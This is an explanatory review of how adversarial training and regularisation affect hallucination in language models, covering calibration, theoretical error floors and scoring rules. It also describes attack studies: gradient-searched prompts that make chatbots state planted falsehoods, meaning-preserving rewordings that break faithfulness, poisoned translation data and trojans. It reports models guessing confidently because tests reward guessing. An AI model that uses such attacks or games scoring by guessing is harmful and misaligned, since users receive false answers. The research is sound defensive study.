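# Adversarial training and regularisation as defences against hallucination in language models

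## What counts as a hallucination, and what the defences change

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Their output is fluent whether or not it is true, and it sometimes includes a made-up date, court case or reference stated as fact. Researchers call this hallucination.

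Adversarial training and regularisation are two families of training methods that might reduce hallucination. Adversarial training exposes a model to inputs, or internal states, chosen to make it fail, and trains it to behave well on them. Regularisation limits how far a model changes during training, or how confident its outputs become. Both are older than today's language models. Adversarial training was developed largely for image classifiers, using manipulated pictures, while regularisation serves mainly to stop models from fitting their training examples too closely. Whether either method makes a language model produce fewer falsehoods depends on which kinds of falsehood are counted, and how.

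### Factual and faithfulness hallucination

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the first author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. These answers are factual hallucinations, meaning false statements about the world presented as fact.

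A faithfulness hallucination is a statement that the document or image supplied to the model does not support. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives the example of a passage about plastic pollution harming marine life and disrupting ocean ecosystems. Asked what harm plastic pollution does, the model answers that it disrupts recycling in cities. That may well be true, but the passage does not support it. Conversely, a faithful summary of a mistaken document repeats the mistake. The difference matters for training because the right answer in a faithfulness task is in the input, while in a factual task without a search tool it has to come from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

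Papers differ in what they count as a hallucination. Alansari and Luqman also classify ignored instructions and faulty arithmetic (answering 50 to 5 + 5 × 5) under faithfulness. In *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) formally define a hallucination as any response to a query q that falls outside F(q), the set of acceptable responses. This definition depends on what F(q) includes. Kalai and colleagues count "I don't know" as a valid response, so declining to answer is never an error in their theory. Li and colleagues count even true statements as hallucinations if the model had no proper basis for them in its training data. That would be very hard to measure, and experiments can score only the narrower sense of a false or unsupported statement.

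Abstention means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. A "confidently wrong" answer can mean a wrong answer given without a warning or an abstention, like the three birthdays, or one to which the model assigns a high probability. An answer can fit the first meaning but not the second, since a model can state a birthday without a warning while assigning that date a probability of a few per cent.

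Calibration is the match between confidence, stated or assigned, and how often the answers are right. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, give the usual measure, expected calibration error. One sorts n answers into M bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

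$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose the answers in one bin have an average confidence of 92%, but only 75% of them are right. If the bin holds a fifth of all answers, this 17-point gap adds 3.4 points to the total calibration error. A well-calibrated model can still be inaccurate. If a model answers every question with 30% confidence and is right three times in ten, its calibration error is zero, but seven in ten of its answers are wrong. Calibration reduces hallucination only if low confidence triggers a warning or an abstention.

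### How a model comes to state a falsehood

Training starts with pretraining on a large body of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training tries to lower the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss doesn't measure whether the text is true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the text has no true-or-false labels, and that spelling follows patterns a model can learn, while a pet's birthday does not. Fine-tuning then continues training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as questions with good replies. Developers usually add reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people or other models prefer. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) finds causes of hallucination in both pretraining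 and fine-tuning: an objective that favours plausible text over true text, false statements in the data, and side effects of fine-tuning.

A model may give a wrong answer because it never learned the fact, because it learned the fact but failed to recall it, or because it learned something false. An accuracy score counts all three the same way.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built a test that separates facts a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but can't recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original text up to the point where the answer appears, and had it either finish the sentence or answer a question. The fact counted as stored if most of the gradable responses to either task were right. It counted as known only if the model correctly answered four ordinary questions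 about it without that text. Two of these ran forwards (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two backwards (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?).

Larger models had stored far more of the facts. The smallest version of Google's Gemma 3, with 1 billion weights, had stored 15% of them, and the version with 27 billion weights had stored 77%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98%, but they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of the facts without intermediate reasoning, and 11 to 12% with it. Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited fifth, but it recalled 63.3% of the stored facts in the first group and 84.6% in the second.

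These figures probably overstate how much the models have stored. The test gives the model helpful context when checking whether it has stored a fact, but a single failed backward question is enough for the fact to count as not known. Developers are also likely to favour Wikipedia in pretraining. Missing knowledge may matter more in specialised subjects. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 difficult questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering to the leading models of late 2025, and the best got 39% right. Their test cannot show how many of the missed facts the models had stored.

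Neither test isolates false claims that a model learned from its training data. Kalai and colleagues describe these as "garbage in, garbage out", because large text collections contain many errors and pretrained models reproduce them. Later training removes some of these errors, such as common misconceptions.

The remedy depends on the source of the error. If the model never learned a fact, someone has to supply it or the model has to abstain. If the model stored the fact but cannot recall it, further training may help, and so may more computation before the answer. In Calderon and colleagues' test, intermediate reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of such facts in models built for that kind of reasoning. If the model learned a falsehood, the obvious place to look is the data. Constraining the weights cannot supply a missing fact, but it might keep later training from disturbing facts that the model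 already recalls.

### Adversarial training and its two meanings

The standard formula comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wanted image classifiers that keep giving the right label when someone alters a picture too slightly for a person to notice:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Bigl[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Bigr]$$

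In this formula, x is an input, y its correct label, θ the model's weights, L the loss, and δ a disturbance from an allowed set S. The inner maximum is the attack, which searches S for the disturbance that raises the loss most, and the outer minimum is the training, which searches for weights that keep the loss low under that disturbance. In practice the two alternate. The program repeatedly changes a picture a little in the direction that raises the loss, bringing the total change back within S if it falls outside. It then updates the weights so that the model gives the altered picture its original label.

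Mądry and colleagues' best classifier of handwritten digits was more than 89% accurate against the strongest attacks they tried, and their classifier of small colour photographs was 46% accurate. A low adversarial loss gives assurance only about the set of disturbances allowed in training, not about anything outside it.

Text needs an adaptation, because there is no word a tiny distance away from "Paris". Researchers therefore disturb the lists of numbers that represent the text inside the model. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, divide the network into an early part f and a late part g and put the disturbance between them:

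$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\bigl(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\bigr)$$

The comparison was noise training, which applies random disturbances of the same size without searching for the worst case. With a well-chosen layer, worst-case training usually gave a better trade-off between ordinary performance and resistance to both unfamiliar attacks and trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted through poisoned data. In some configurations, though, adversarial training made a language model more susceptible to its trojan.

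That work did not target false statements of fact, and neither do Zhang and Birrell (2026). In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, they address prompts that draw harmful replies from a model. Their method disturbs the model's input representations and gives extra weight to the hardest examples.

The term y in the formula limits what this kind of training can do for factual accuracy, because the objective rewards giving the same answer y under disturbance whether or not y is true. That steadiness could help the model recall a true answer it has learned, but it also makes a false answer harder to correct. For a fact that appears nowhere in the training examples, there is no y, so nothing in the objective directly favours a true answer or an abstention.

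Writers on hallucination also use "adversarial training" for a simpler method, fine-tuning on a curated set of trick questions with correct replies. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) describes it as the use of counterfactual or misleading prompts. A suitable question would be "Who was the first person to travel to Mars?", which Alansari and Luqman use as an illustration. Their example of a hallucinated answer is "Sarah Collins in 2022", and the training reply would be that nobody has been there. This method has no inner maximum, because people or another model pick the questions and the model is then trained on them with the ordinary loss. It can teach a model to reject a false premise or to abstain, which disturbing its internal states does not do by itself, but nothing ensures that the chosen questions are the worst ones.

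Because both procedures are called adversarial training, evidence for one can end up being cited for the other. In their comparison of prevention methods, Lamba and colleagues attribute a robust accuracy of 89.3% to adversarial training. That figure comes from image classifiers and fits Mądry and colleagues' result on handwritten digits, so it is not evidence about trick questions. Lamba and colleagues caution that such robustness may not fully transfer to language.

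### What each kind of regularisation restrains

Most regularisation adds a penalty to the ordinary loss, so training minimises L(θ) + λR(θ). R measures what the developer wants to limit, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Weight decay penalises large weights by setting R to the sum of their squares, ‖θ‖². Training then pulls every weight towards zero unless a larger value improves the fit to the data enough to offset the penalty. This discourages a model from using large weights to fit a few individual examples.

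Weight decay pulls weights towards zero, which is an odd target in fine-tuning because the starting weights θ₀ already contain what the model has learned. An alternative is to penalise the distance between the current weights θ and the starting weights, ‖θ − θ₀‖². Some variants penalise changes more heavily in weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Freezing part of the network is the extreme case.

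Distance between weights is a rough guide to behaviour, because a small shift in some weights can change the output a great deal. A KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler) therefore restrains the outputs directly. For an input x it compares the probabilities that the earlier model p₀ and the current model p assign to each possible next token t:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p)=\sum_t p_0(t\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_0(t\mid x)}{p(t\mid x)}$$

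The sum is zero when the two models agree, and it grows when the current model gives little probability to tokens that the earlier one favoured. Fine-tuning with a penalty that keeps the model close to an earlier copy of itself is a form of self-distillation, and it protects old answers whether they are right or wrong.

Label smoothing also acts on the outputs, but does not need an earlier model. Ordinary training gives the token that came next in the text a target probability of 100%. Label smoothing lowers that target, say to about 90%, and spreads the rest over the whole vocabulary. Training then no longer rewards confidence close to 100%. Label smoothing lowers the target equally for facts the model has learned well and facts it has not, so it may improve calibration but is not certain to.

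In early stopping, the developer ends training when the error on held-out examples stops falling. This limits how far the weights can move, and it needs no penalty term. The timing may matter for hallucination in particular, because Kalai and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on new information first lowered the hallucination rate and later raised it.

The general argument for regularisation is that it reduces overfitting, which Lamba and colleagues list among the causes of hallucination. An overfitted model has memorised its examples instead of learning the pattern behind them. But some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern and can only be memorised. Regularisation strong enough to stop a model from memorising single examples could therefore keep it from learning rare facts, the kind for which Kalai and colleagues derive a statistical lower bound on errors.

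### Changing the examples instead

Data-quality interventions change the training data but not the training objective. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists filtering, deduplication and the use of high-quality structured or instructional data. Lamba and colleagues add automated fact-checking and human annotation.

If a web page in the training data gives a wrong birth date, filtering removes the page and correction replaces the date. Relabelling changes the reply attached to a training question about the date. Deduplication deletes extra copies of the page so that the model is not trained on the error repeatedly, while repetition adds copies of a page with the correct date. Deduplication and repetition can work against each other, because removing copies of a true statement may leave a rare fact appearing only once.

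Training a model to abstain is similar to relabelling. The procedure in *Deep Learning for Physicists* is to ask a model the same simple question in several wordings and, where its answers are unreliable, to fine-tune it to reply that it does not know. The loss stays the same and only the target reply changes. The new reply changes when the model answers but adds no information about the world.

### Why accuracy alone misleads

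A model that can abstain may answer a question correctly, answer it incorrectly or not answer it. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, which presents a test of short factual questions, puts questions that a model does not attempt in a separate class.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 55 |
| Wrong | 40 | 10 |
| Abstained | 0 | 35 |
| Accuracy (right ÷ all questions) | 60% | 55% |
| Share of all questions answered wrongly | 40% | 10% |
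| Error rate among answers given | 40 ÷ 100 = 40% | 10 ÷ 65 = 15.4% |

A's accuracy is five points higher than B's, but A gives four times as many false answers. Their ranking depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns none, and a wrong answer loses k points, A scores 60 − 40k and B scores 55 − 10k, so B ranks higher when k exceeds one sixth. Measuring accuracy alone is equivalent to setting k to zero, and Kalai and colleagues show that under such scoring abstaining is never the best response, however unsure the model is.

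OpenAI reported that its o4-mini model answered 24% of SimpleQA questions correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The newer model's accuracy across all questions is slightly lower, but it gave about a third as many wrong answers. It still got 54% of the questions it answered wrong, compared with 76% for o4-mini.

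Jackson and colleagues calculate a "hallucination rate" with yet another denominator, dividing wrong answers by all responses that were not fully correct, including abstentions. By that measure, A scores 100% and B 22%. The rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it lacks the right answer, so it can look reassuringly low even when the model performs poorly. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of only 26% in their test, but its accuracy was 16%, which means it gave about 22 wrong answers and 16 right ones per 100 questions.

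A low error count is not enough either. If B were model A after some defence, the defence would have removed 30 wrong answers and a net five right ones. A stricter defence could remove every error by making the model abstain on everything. Jackson and colleagues' main index subtracts wrong answers from right ones, and they note that a model that never answered would have placed fourth on it among the 36 they tested.

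## What theory says about errors that training cannot remove

Some facts, such as what a stranger ate for lunch last Tuesday, cannot be worked out from similar facts about other people. A model has a basis for stating such a fact only if it was in the training data. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used facts of this kind to prove a lower limit on how often a base model (one that has only been pretrained) generates falsehoods. The limit holds for any training algorithm, even if the training data contain no errors.

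### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala distinguish arbitrary facts from systematic ones, such as 572 < 120,523, which a model can get right by learning a rule. One of their arbitrary facts is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. People do write sentences like this, so a model that predicts text well has to give them some probability. When the same model generates text, it will therefore sometimes describe lunches that never happened.

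How often this happens depends on the missing mass, the chance that the next statement from the same source contains a fact absent from the training data. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, infers this chance from the training data. Suppose that of ten training statements about birthdays, four give Einstein's, four give Mozart's, and two each give the birthday of a person mentioned nowhere else. Removing any one of the eight statements about Einstein or Mozart leaves its fact in the data, but removing either of the other two does not, so a new statement has roughly a 20% chance of containing a fact that the data lack. This 20% is the monofact rate, which is the share of all statements whose fact appears only once (two in ten), not the share of distinct facts that appear only once (two in four).

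The bound also depends on miscalibration. Unlike the calibration error in the previous section, this compares how often the model generates statements with how often they occur in the source of the training text. A model is calibrated if, for every probability z, the statements that it generates with probability z occur in the source with an average frequency of z. This requirement is modest, because even a model that generates every possible statement equally often meets it.

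A calibrated model has to give unseen statements about as much total probability as the source does, which is the missing mass. It cannot tell which unseen statements are true, and the false ones far outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that probability falls on falsehoods. With at least 99% probability over training sets,

$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\ge\;\text{monofact rate}-\text{miscalibration}-300\,\frac{|F|}{|H|}-\frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

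where F is the set of true statements of the kind in question, H is the set of false ones, and n is the number of training documents.

The proof assumes that each document contains at most one such fact, and that all documents are true and drawn independently from an unchanging source. It also assumes that false statements greatly outnumber true ones. The most important assumption is that, after training, no unseen statement stands out as more likely than the others to be true or to appear more often. This assumption fails for people with regular habits, since a model can learn that someone eats the same lunch every day.

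Suppose the monofact rate is 20% and miscalibration is 3%. If there are 100,000 false statements for every true one, the third term is 0.3 percentage points, and with a million documents the last term is 0.7 points. The model must then hallucinate in at least 20 − 3 − 0.3 − 0.7 = 16% of the statements of this kind it generates.

No one can prove a much higher minimum hallucination rate in general. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple learner that memorises every fact in its data. In their example, it repeats one of those facts 80% of the time and otherwise picks an unseen statement at random. It is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates at most 20% of the time. It also gets right every fact that it saw only once. The monofact rate estimates how much is missing from the data, and the unavoidable errors are about those missing facts.

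The bound is hard to apply to real models because measuring this kind of miscalibration is often computationally infeasible. Kalai and Vempala also concede that real text may break their assumptions in ways that help. For instance, documents that contain several facts might make a model less likely to hallucinate.

### From judging statements to generating them

Kalai and Vempala left out questions and abstentions, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) include both in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. This is the *Nature* version of the 2025 paper that described the three invented birthdays. Their proof relates writing to the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

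The test for this task is an even mix of valid statements, in the proportions in which they occur in the training text, and errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can take it without further training. One accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where E is the set of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. If err<sub>v</sub> is the share of the test that this rule gets wrong, and err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, then

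$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{v}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

V is the set of valid statements. The last term, δ, is a weak measure of miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their share of the training text.

The factor of two arises because the test's even mix of valid statements and errors halves the weight of each. The model generates each wrongly accepted error with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice the error's weight in the test, 1/(2|E|). Each wrongly rejected valid statement has half the weight in the test that it has in the training text. A calibrated model generates statements from the rejected group about as often as they appear in that text. The valid statements in this group have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, because the model generates each with a probability of 1/|E| or less,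 and the rest of the group's output consists of errors.

Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects every date. The right date makes up half the test, so the test error is 50%. Since δ is zero, the formula gives a lower bound of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, on the model's own error rate. The actual rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

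For questions about arbitrary facts, the floor again depends on the monofact rate. The theorem subtracts three terms from that rate: δ, 2/364 in the case of birthdays, and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, which shrinks as the number of training examples N grows. With a monofact rate of 20%, a δ of 3% and a billion examples, the floor is 20 − 3 − 0.55 − 0.5, or about 16%. Kalai and Vempala's formula gives no floor for birthdays, because its 300/364 term alone subtracts 82 points. Kalai and colleagues add that an experiment by Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns largely supports the relationship between monofacts, calibration and hallucination.

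Adding abstentions to the pretraining text doesn't remove the floor, since a calibrated model abstains only about as often as the text does. Pretraining also tends to keep δ small. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the loss as the probabilities of all accepted statements are scaled up or down together. If that slope were not zero, training could lower the loss by rescaling those probabilities.

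### What follows for adversarial training and regularisation

Neither theorem was written with these defences in mind, so the consequences below are inferences.

The 2025 version of the proof relies on the fact that training cannot depend on answers that are missing from the data. One can therefore imagine someone drawing the missing birthdays at random after training has finished. However the developer trained the model, each guess then has a 1 in 365 chance of being right:

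$$\text{expected error rate on unseen birthdays}=\text{share answered}\times\frac{364}{365}$$

If a model is asked for 1,000 birthdays that were not in its training data, it will get about 997 wrong if it answers every time and about 100 wrong if it answers only 100 times. Weight decay, a KL penalty or training on worst-case disturbances may change which date the model gives, but not the odds that it is right, so on such questions they can reduce errors only by making the model abstain more often. In the theorem, abstaining more often than abstentions occur in the training text is a form of miscalibration.

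A regularisation penalty also adds no information about a fact that appears only once in the training data. If the penalty keeps the model from memorising such facts, which is the risk described in the previous section, it pushes the error rate above the theoretical minimum.

In open-ended writing, where a model chooses its own subject, it can also avoid errors by keeping to familiar facts. This too is miscalibration, because unfamiliar facts then appear less often than in the source. But miscalibration reduces errors only when the model gives unseen statements too little probability. Suppose the missing mass is 20%, and a model gives 5% of its probability to unseen statements, spread evenly. Its miscalibration is 15 points, the main terms of Kalai and Vempala's bound give a floor of 5%, and it hallucinates about 5% of the time. If it gives unseen statements 30% instead, its miscalibration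 is 10 points and the floor is 10%, but it hallucinates about 30% of the time. Label smoothing spreads probability over the whole vocabulary, so without a rule for abstaining it could push a model towards giving unseen statements too much probability.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove a general version of this point. They define a model's innovation as the probability it gives to statements outside its training data. In Kalai and Vempala's setting, a model that hallucinates must innovate, and one that innovates will hallucinate with high probability. Giving up calibration therefore doesn't help if the model still produces new statements.

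Das and Srivastava also make one fewer assumption. Without the assumption that unseen statements are equally frequent on average, Kalai and Vempala's floor weakens as the training data grow and eventually disappears, so enough data might still have solved the problem. The new floor depends on the innovation rate and does not weaken in this way. Its main weakness is its crude definition of truth, under which a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even a correct one.

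Regularisation can leave a model miscalibrated. If the loss includes a penalty λR, training converges where any further gain from rescaling the probabilities would be cancelled by a larger penalty. At that point, provided the model can carry out this rescaling, δ equals λ times the slope of R under it. A stronger penalty can therefore leave a larger δ, but the formula doesn't determine whether probability moves towards familiar facts, abstentions or new falsehoods.

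There is also a theoretical argument in favour of regularisation, though it concerns the gap between a model's performance on training questions and on new ones. Gumaan (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, applies a standard result from learning theory, the PAC-Bayes bound. With probability at least 1 − η,

$$R\;\le\;\hat{R}+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(1/\eta)}{2n}}$$

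R̂ is the hallucination rate on n training questions, and R is the rate on new questions of the same kind. P is a probability distribution over models chosen before training, Q is the distribution after training, and the KL term measures how far Q is from P. If P is centred on the model before fine-tuning, as Gumaan suggests, penalising movement away from that model makes the KL term smaller. With 100,000 questions and η at 5%, cutting the KL term from 1,000 to 100 lowers the upper limit on how far R can exceed R̂ from 7.1 percentage points to 2.3.

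This does not change R̂, and a model has to diverge from its prior to learn arbitrary facts. Storing one birthday takes about ln 365 ≈ 5.9 units of divergence. A model that memorised a different birthday for each of the n questions would need about 5.9n units, which pushes the bound above 100%, where it guarantees nothing. A penalty strong enough to keep the guarantee useful would therefore stop the model from memorising most of the birthdays. Gumaan regards the bound as mostly conceptual, and notes that large models can fit their training data almost perfectly and still hallucinate on new questions.

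Adversarial training and regularisation have more scope to reduce errors that do not come from missing data. References to books and articles usually appear many times in the training text, in places such as CVs and indexes, so the monofact rate does not explain why models invent them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model may represent such information poorly. Errors in counting letters are another example. In Kalai and colleagues' ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, whereas DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and found one. The theorems do not settle whether either type of defence reduces errors like these, or the failures to recall stored facts that Calderon and colleagues measured.

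### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Despite the title of their paper, Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues give the counterexample of a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is a very poor model of the text people write, so its δ is large. The floor applies to models that closely imitate their training text, and later training can make a model imitate that text less closely. OpenAI's figures for GPT-4 are consistent with this, since reinforcement learning reduced hallucination and worsened calibration. However, OpenAI measured calibration on a multiple-choice exam, which is a different kind of calibration from the one in the theorem.

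Gumaan takes the opposite view, citing a proof that no computable model can match every computable source of correct answers. The disagreement is largely about abstention. The proof shows that any model will lack the right answer to some questions, but this leads to a hallucination only if the model answers anyway. Das and Srivastava mention another recent framework by Wu and colleagues in which hallucination is inevitable even for uncalibrated models.

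Avoiding falsehoods can also reduce the range of valid statements a model produces. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data either produces some invalid statements or fails to produce the full range of valid ones. The database program is an extreme case, since it avoids all errors by rarely answering.

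### Why grading rewards guessing

Models can avoid these errors by abstaining, but they often guess instead. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the way developers test them. When a test scores only accuracy, even guessing a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than answering "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful reply gets 3 or 4 and a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so it may favour guessing too. Developers choose data, architectures and algorithms partly by such scores. This is a plausible account of incentives, but the study did not measure how much hallucination these incentives cause.

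The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. For a confidence threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 version printed 2 here, contrary to its own formula.) A model that is right with probability c can expect

$$c-3(1-c)=4c-3$$

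points from answering. This is above zero only if c is greater than 0.75. At 90% confidence it should answer, for an expected 0.6 points, and at 60% it should abstain, because answering would lose 0.6 points on average. A random birthday guess would lose almost 3. Under this rule, Model A in the previous section's table scores −60 and Model B scores 25, although A has the higher accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues tested the effect of scoring on four leading models in February 2026, using the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. As a simple defence, each model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The questions did not mention any scoring rule.

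| | Right, without → with the check | Wrong, without → with the check | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 43 → 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 5 → 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 2 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 7 → 14 |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers. A developer who looked only at accuracy would still reject it for all four models, but it improved every model's score when wrong answers carried a one-point penalty.

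When the questions included the scoring rule, the check raised every model's score at every penalty. For the test without a penalty, though, Kalai and colleagues replaced the abstention step with choosing the better of the two answers, so that result is for a different defence. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering, even though the questions included the penalty for a mistake.

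A stated scoring rule can also make a cautious model guess. GPT-5-mini's abstention rate fell from 63.2% to 1.5% when it was instructed that only right answers counted. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. But about nine in ten of the extra answers were wrong, so its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people who use chatbots rarely say how sure they want an answer to be. A model that abstains well when told the penalty for a wrong answer may still misjudge when to abstain in ordinary conversation, where it has to infer from the question how much a mistake would matter.

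## Experiments that trigger fabrication and train against it

If a model has stored a fact but recalls it unreliably, a small change to the question may turn a right answer into a wrong one. The theorems in the previous section do not rule out training such errors away, so they are the natural target for adversarial training and noise training. The first experiments used translation programs, several years before chatbots were widely used.

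### Translations that lose the source text

A translation system is given the source text, so a fluent translation unrelated to it is an extreme faithfulness hallucination. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) produced such translations in two ways.

The first was to disturb sentences that the system had memorised. To find these, they trained ten small German-to-English systems, each on about 101,000 pairs drawn at random from a set of 160,000. The memorisation value of a pair i is the gap in translation quality between the systems that trained on it and those that did not:

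$$\mathrm{mem}(i)=\mathbb{E}[\text{quality on } i\mid i \text{ included}]-\mathbb{E}[\text{quality on } i\mid i \text{ left out}]$$

A high value means that a system translates the sentence well only if it has seen that sentence in training. Raunak and colleagues took the 100 pairs with the highest values and 100 random others, and put a common word in front of each German sentence, trying 30 words in turn. They counted a hallucination when the system had translated the original sentence acceptably but the new translation had almost nothing in common with the old one. This happened at least once for 51 of the 100 memorised sentences and for 1 of the 100 others. The gap was smaller, at 8 and 4, when the measure of quality was an exact match with the reference translation.

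This seems to support regularisation, which discourages memorising. However, Raunak and colleagues connect their result to Feldman's theory that memorising single examples of rare cases is sometimes the best way to do well on similar cases later. A system that memorised less might be more stable under perturbation but worse at rare sentences. Similarly, strong regularisation might make a language model worse at recalling birthdays that rarely appear in its training data.

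The second way, which needed no disturbance, was to add mismatched sentence pairs to the training data. Raunak and colleagues added 21,000 of them, about 12% of the total, in four patterns. In one pattern, 21 English sentences appeared 1,000 times each, each time paired with a different, unrelated German sentence. A system trained on clean data correctly translated a German sentence about an unpleasant situation to avoid in future. The system trained with the repeated English sentences turned it into a remark about a football player who had never experienced such a victory. When the German sentences were repeated and the English ones varied, the output for the same sentence was a partly repetitive passage about the US and "the past two decades".

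Adversarial training offers no obvious help with this second kind of error, since it would reinforce the mismatched translations along with the correct ones.

### Attacks on chatbots

Yao, Ning and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Lies*, argued that hallucinations are a form of adversarial example, like an image that a classifier mislabels after an imperceptible change. They collected common-sense questions that a model answered correctly and altered each answer to make it false, for instance by naming Donald Trump as the winner of the 2020 US presidential election. They then used the model's gradients to search for a prompt that would make it give the false answer. One version of the search replaced a few words of the original question, while the other started from random tokens and produced a string that is meaningless to people.

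With altered questions, the attack succeeded 92.3% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 53.8% on Llama-2-7B-chat, two open models with 7 billion weights each. With meaningless strings, it succeeded 80.8% and 30.8% of the time. People judged whether each reply matched the planned falsehood. The four rates match 24, 14, 21 and 8 successes out of 26, so the test may have used only 26 questions.

Yao and colleagues also give a proof that a suitable disturbance can make an attention block, the part of the network that combines information from different positions in the text, produce whatever output one likes. Let e_j be the numbers that represent the token at position j, and e_t those of a chosen target token. One adds e_t − e_j at every position. Since the attention weights A_ij sum to one, the block's output is

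$$\sum_j A_{ij}W_V\bigl(e_j+(e_t-e_j)\bigr)=W_V e_t\sum_j A_{ij}=W_V e_t$$

But this disturbance replaces the whole input with copies of the target token, so the model's output should be expected to change. The result therefore does not apply to the small disturbances that adversarial training allows.

The experiments show that a prompt can make these models state falsehoods about things they normally get right. Ordinary hallucinations may have a different cause. DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong birthdays without an adversarial prompt, and if it had never stored the correct date, rewording the question would not have supplied it.

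Replacing words can also change a question's meaning, and a different answer is then unsurprising. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, counted an attack only if a judge model classified the original and reworded questions as implying each other. They tested ten models on questions about a supplied document, which the attacks left unchanged. One of their attacks adapts SECA, a 2025 method that searches for rewordings that make a model choose a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions.

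In tests on five models available only through a paid interface, including three versions of GPT-5, this attack made 10 to 40% of previously faithful answers unfaithful on a general dataset, 16 to 51% on a financial one, and 47 to 70% on a third, FaithEval. On FaithEval, GPT-5-mini's share of faithful answers fell from 72% to 22%.

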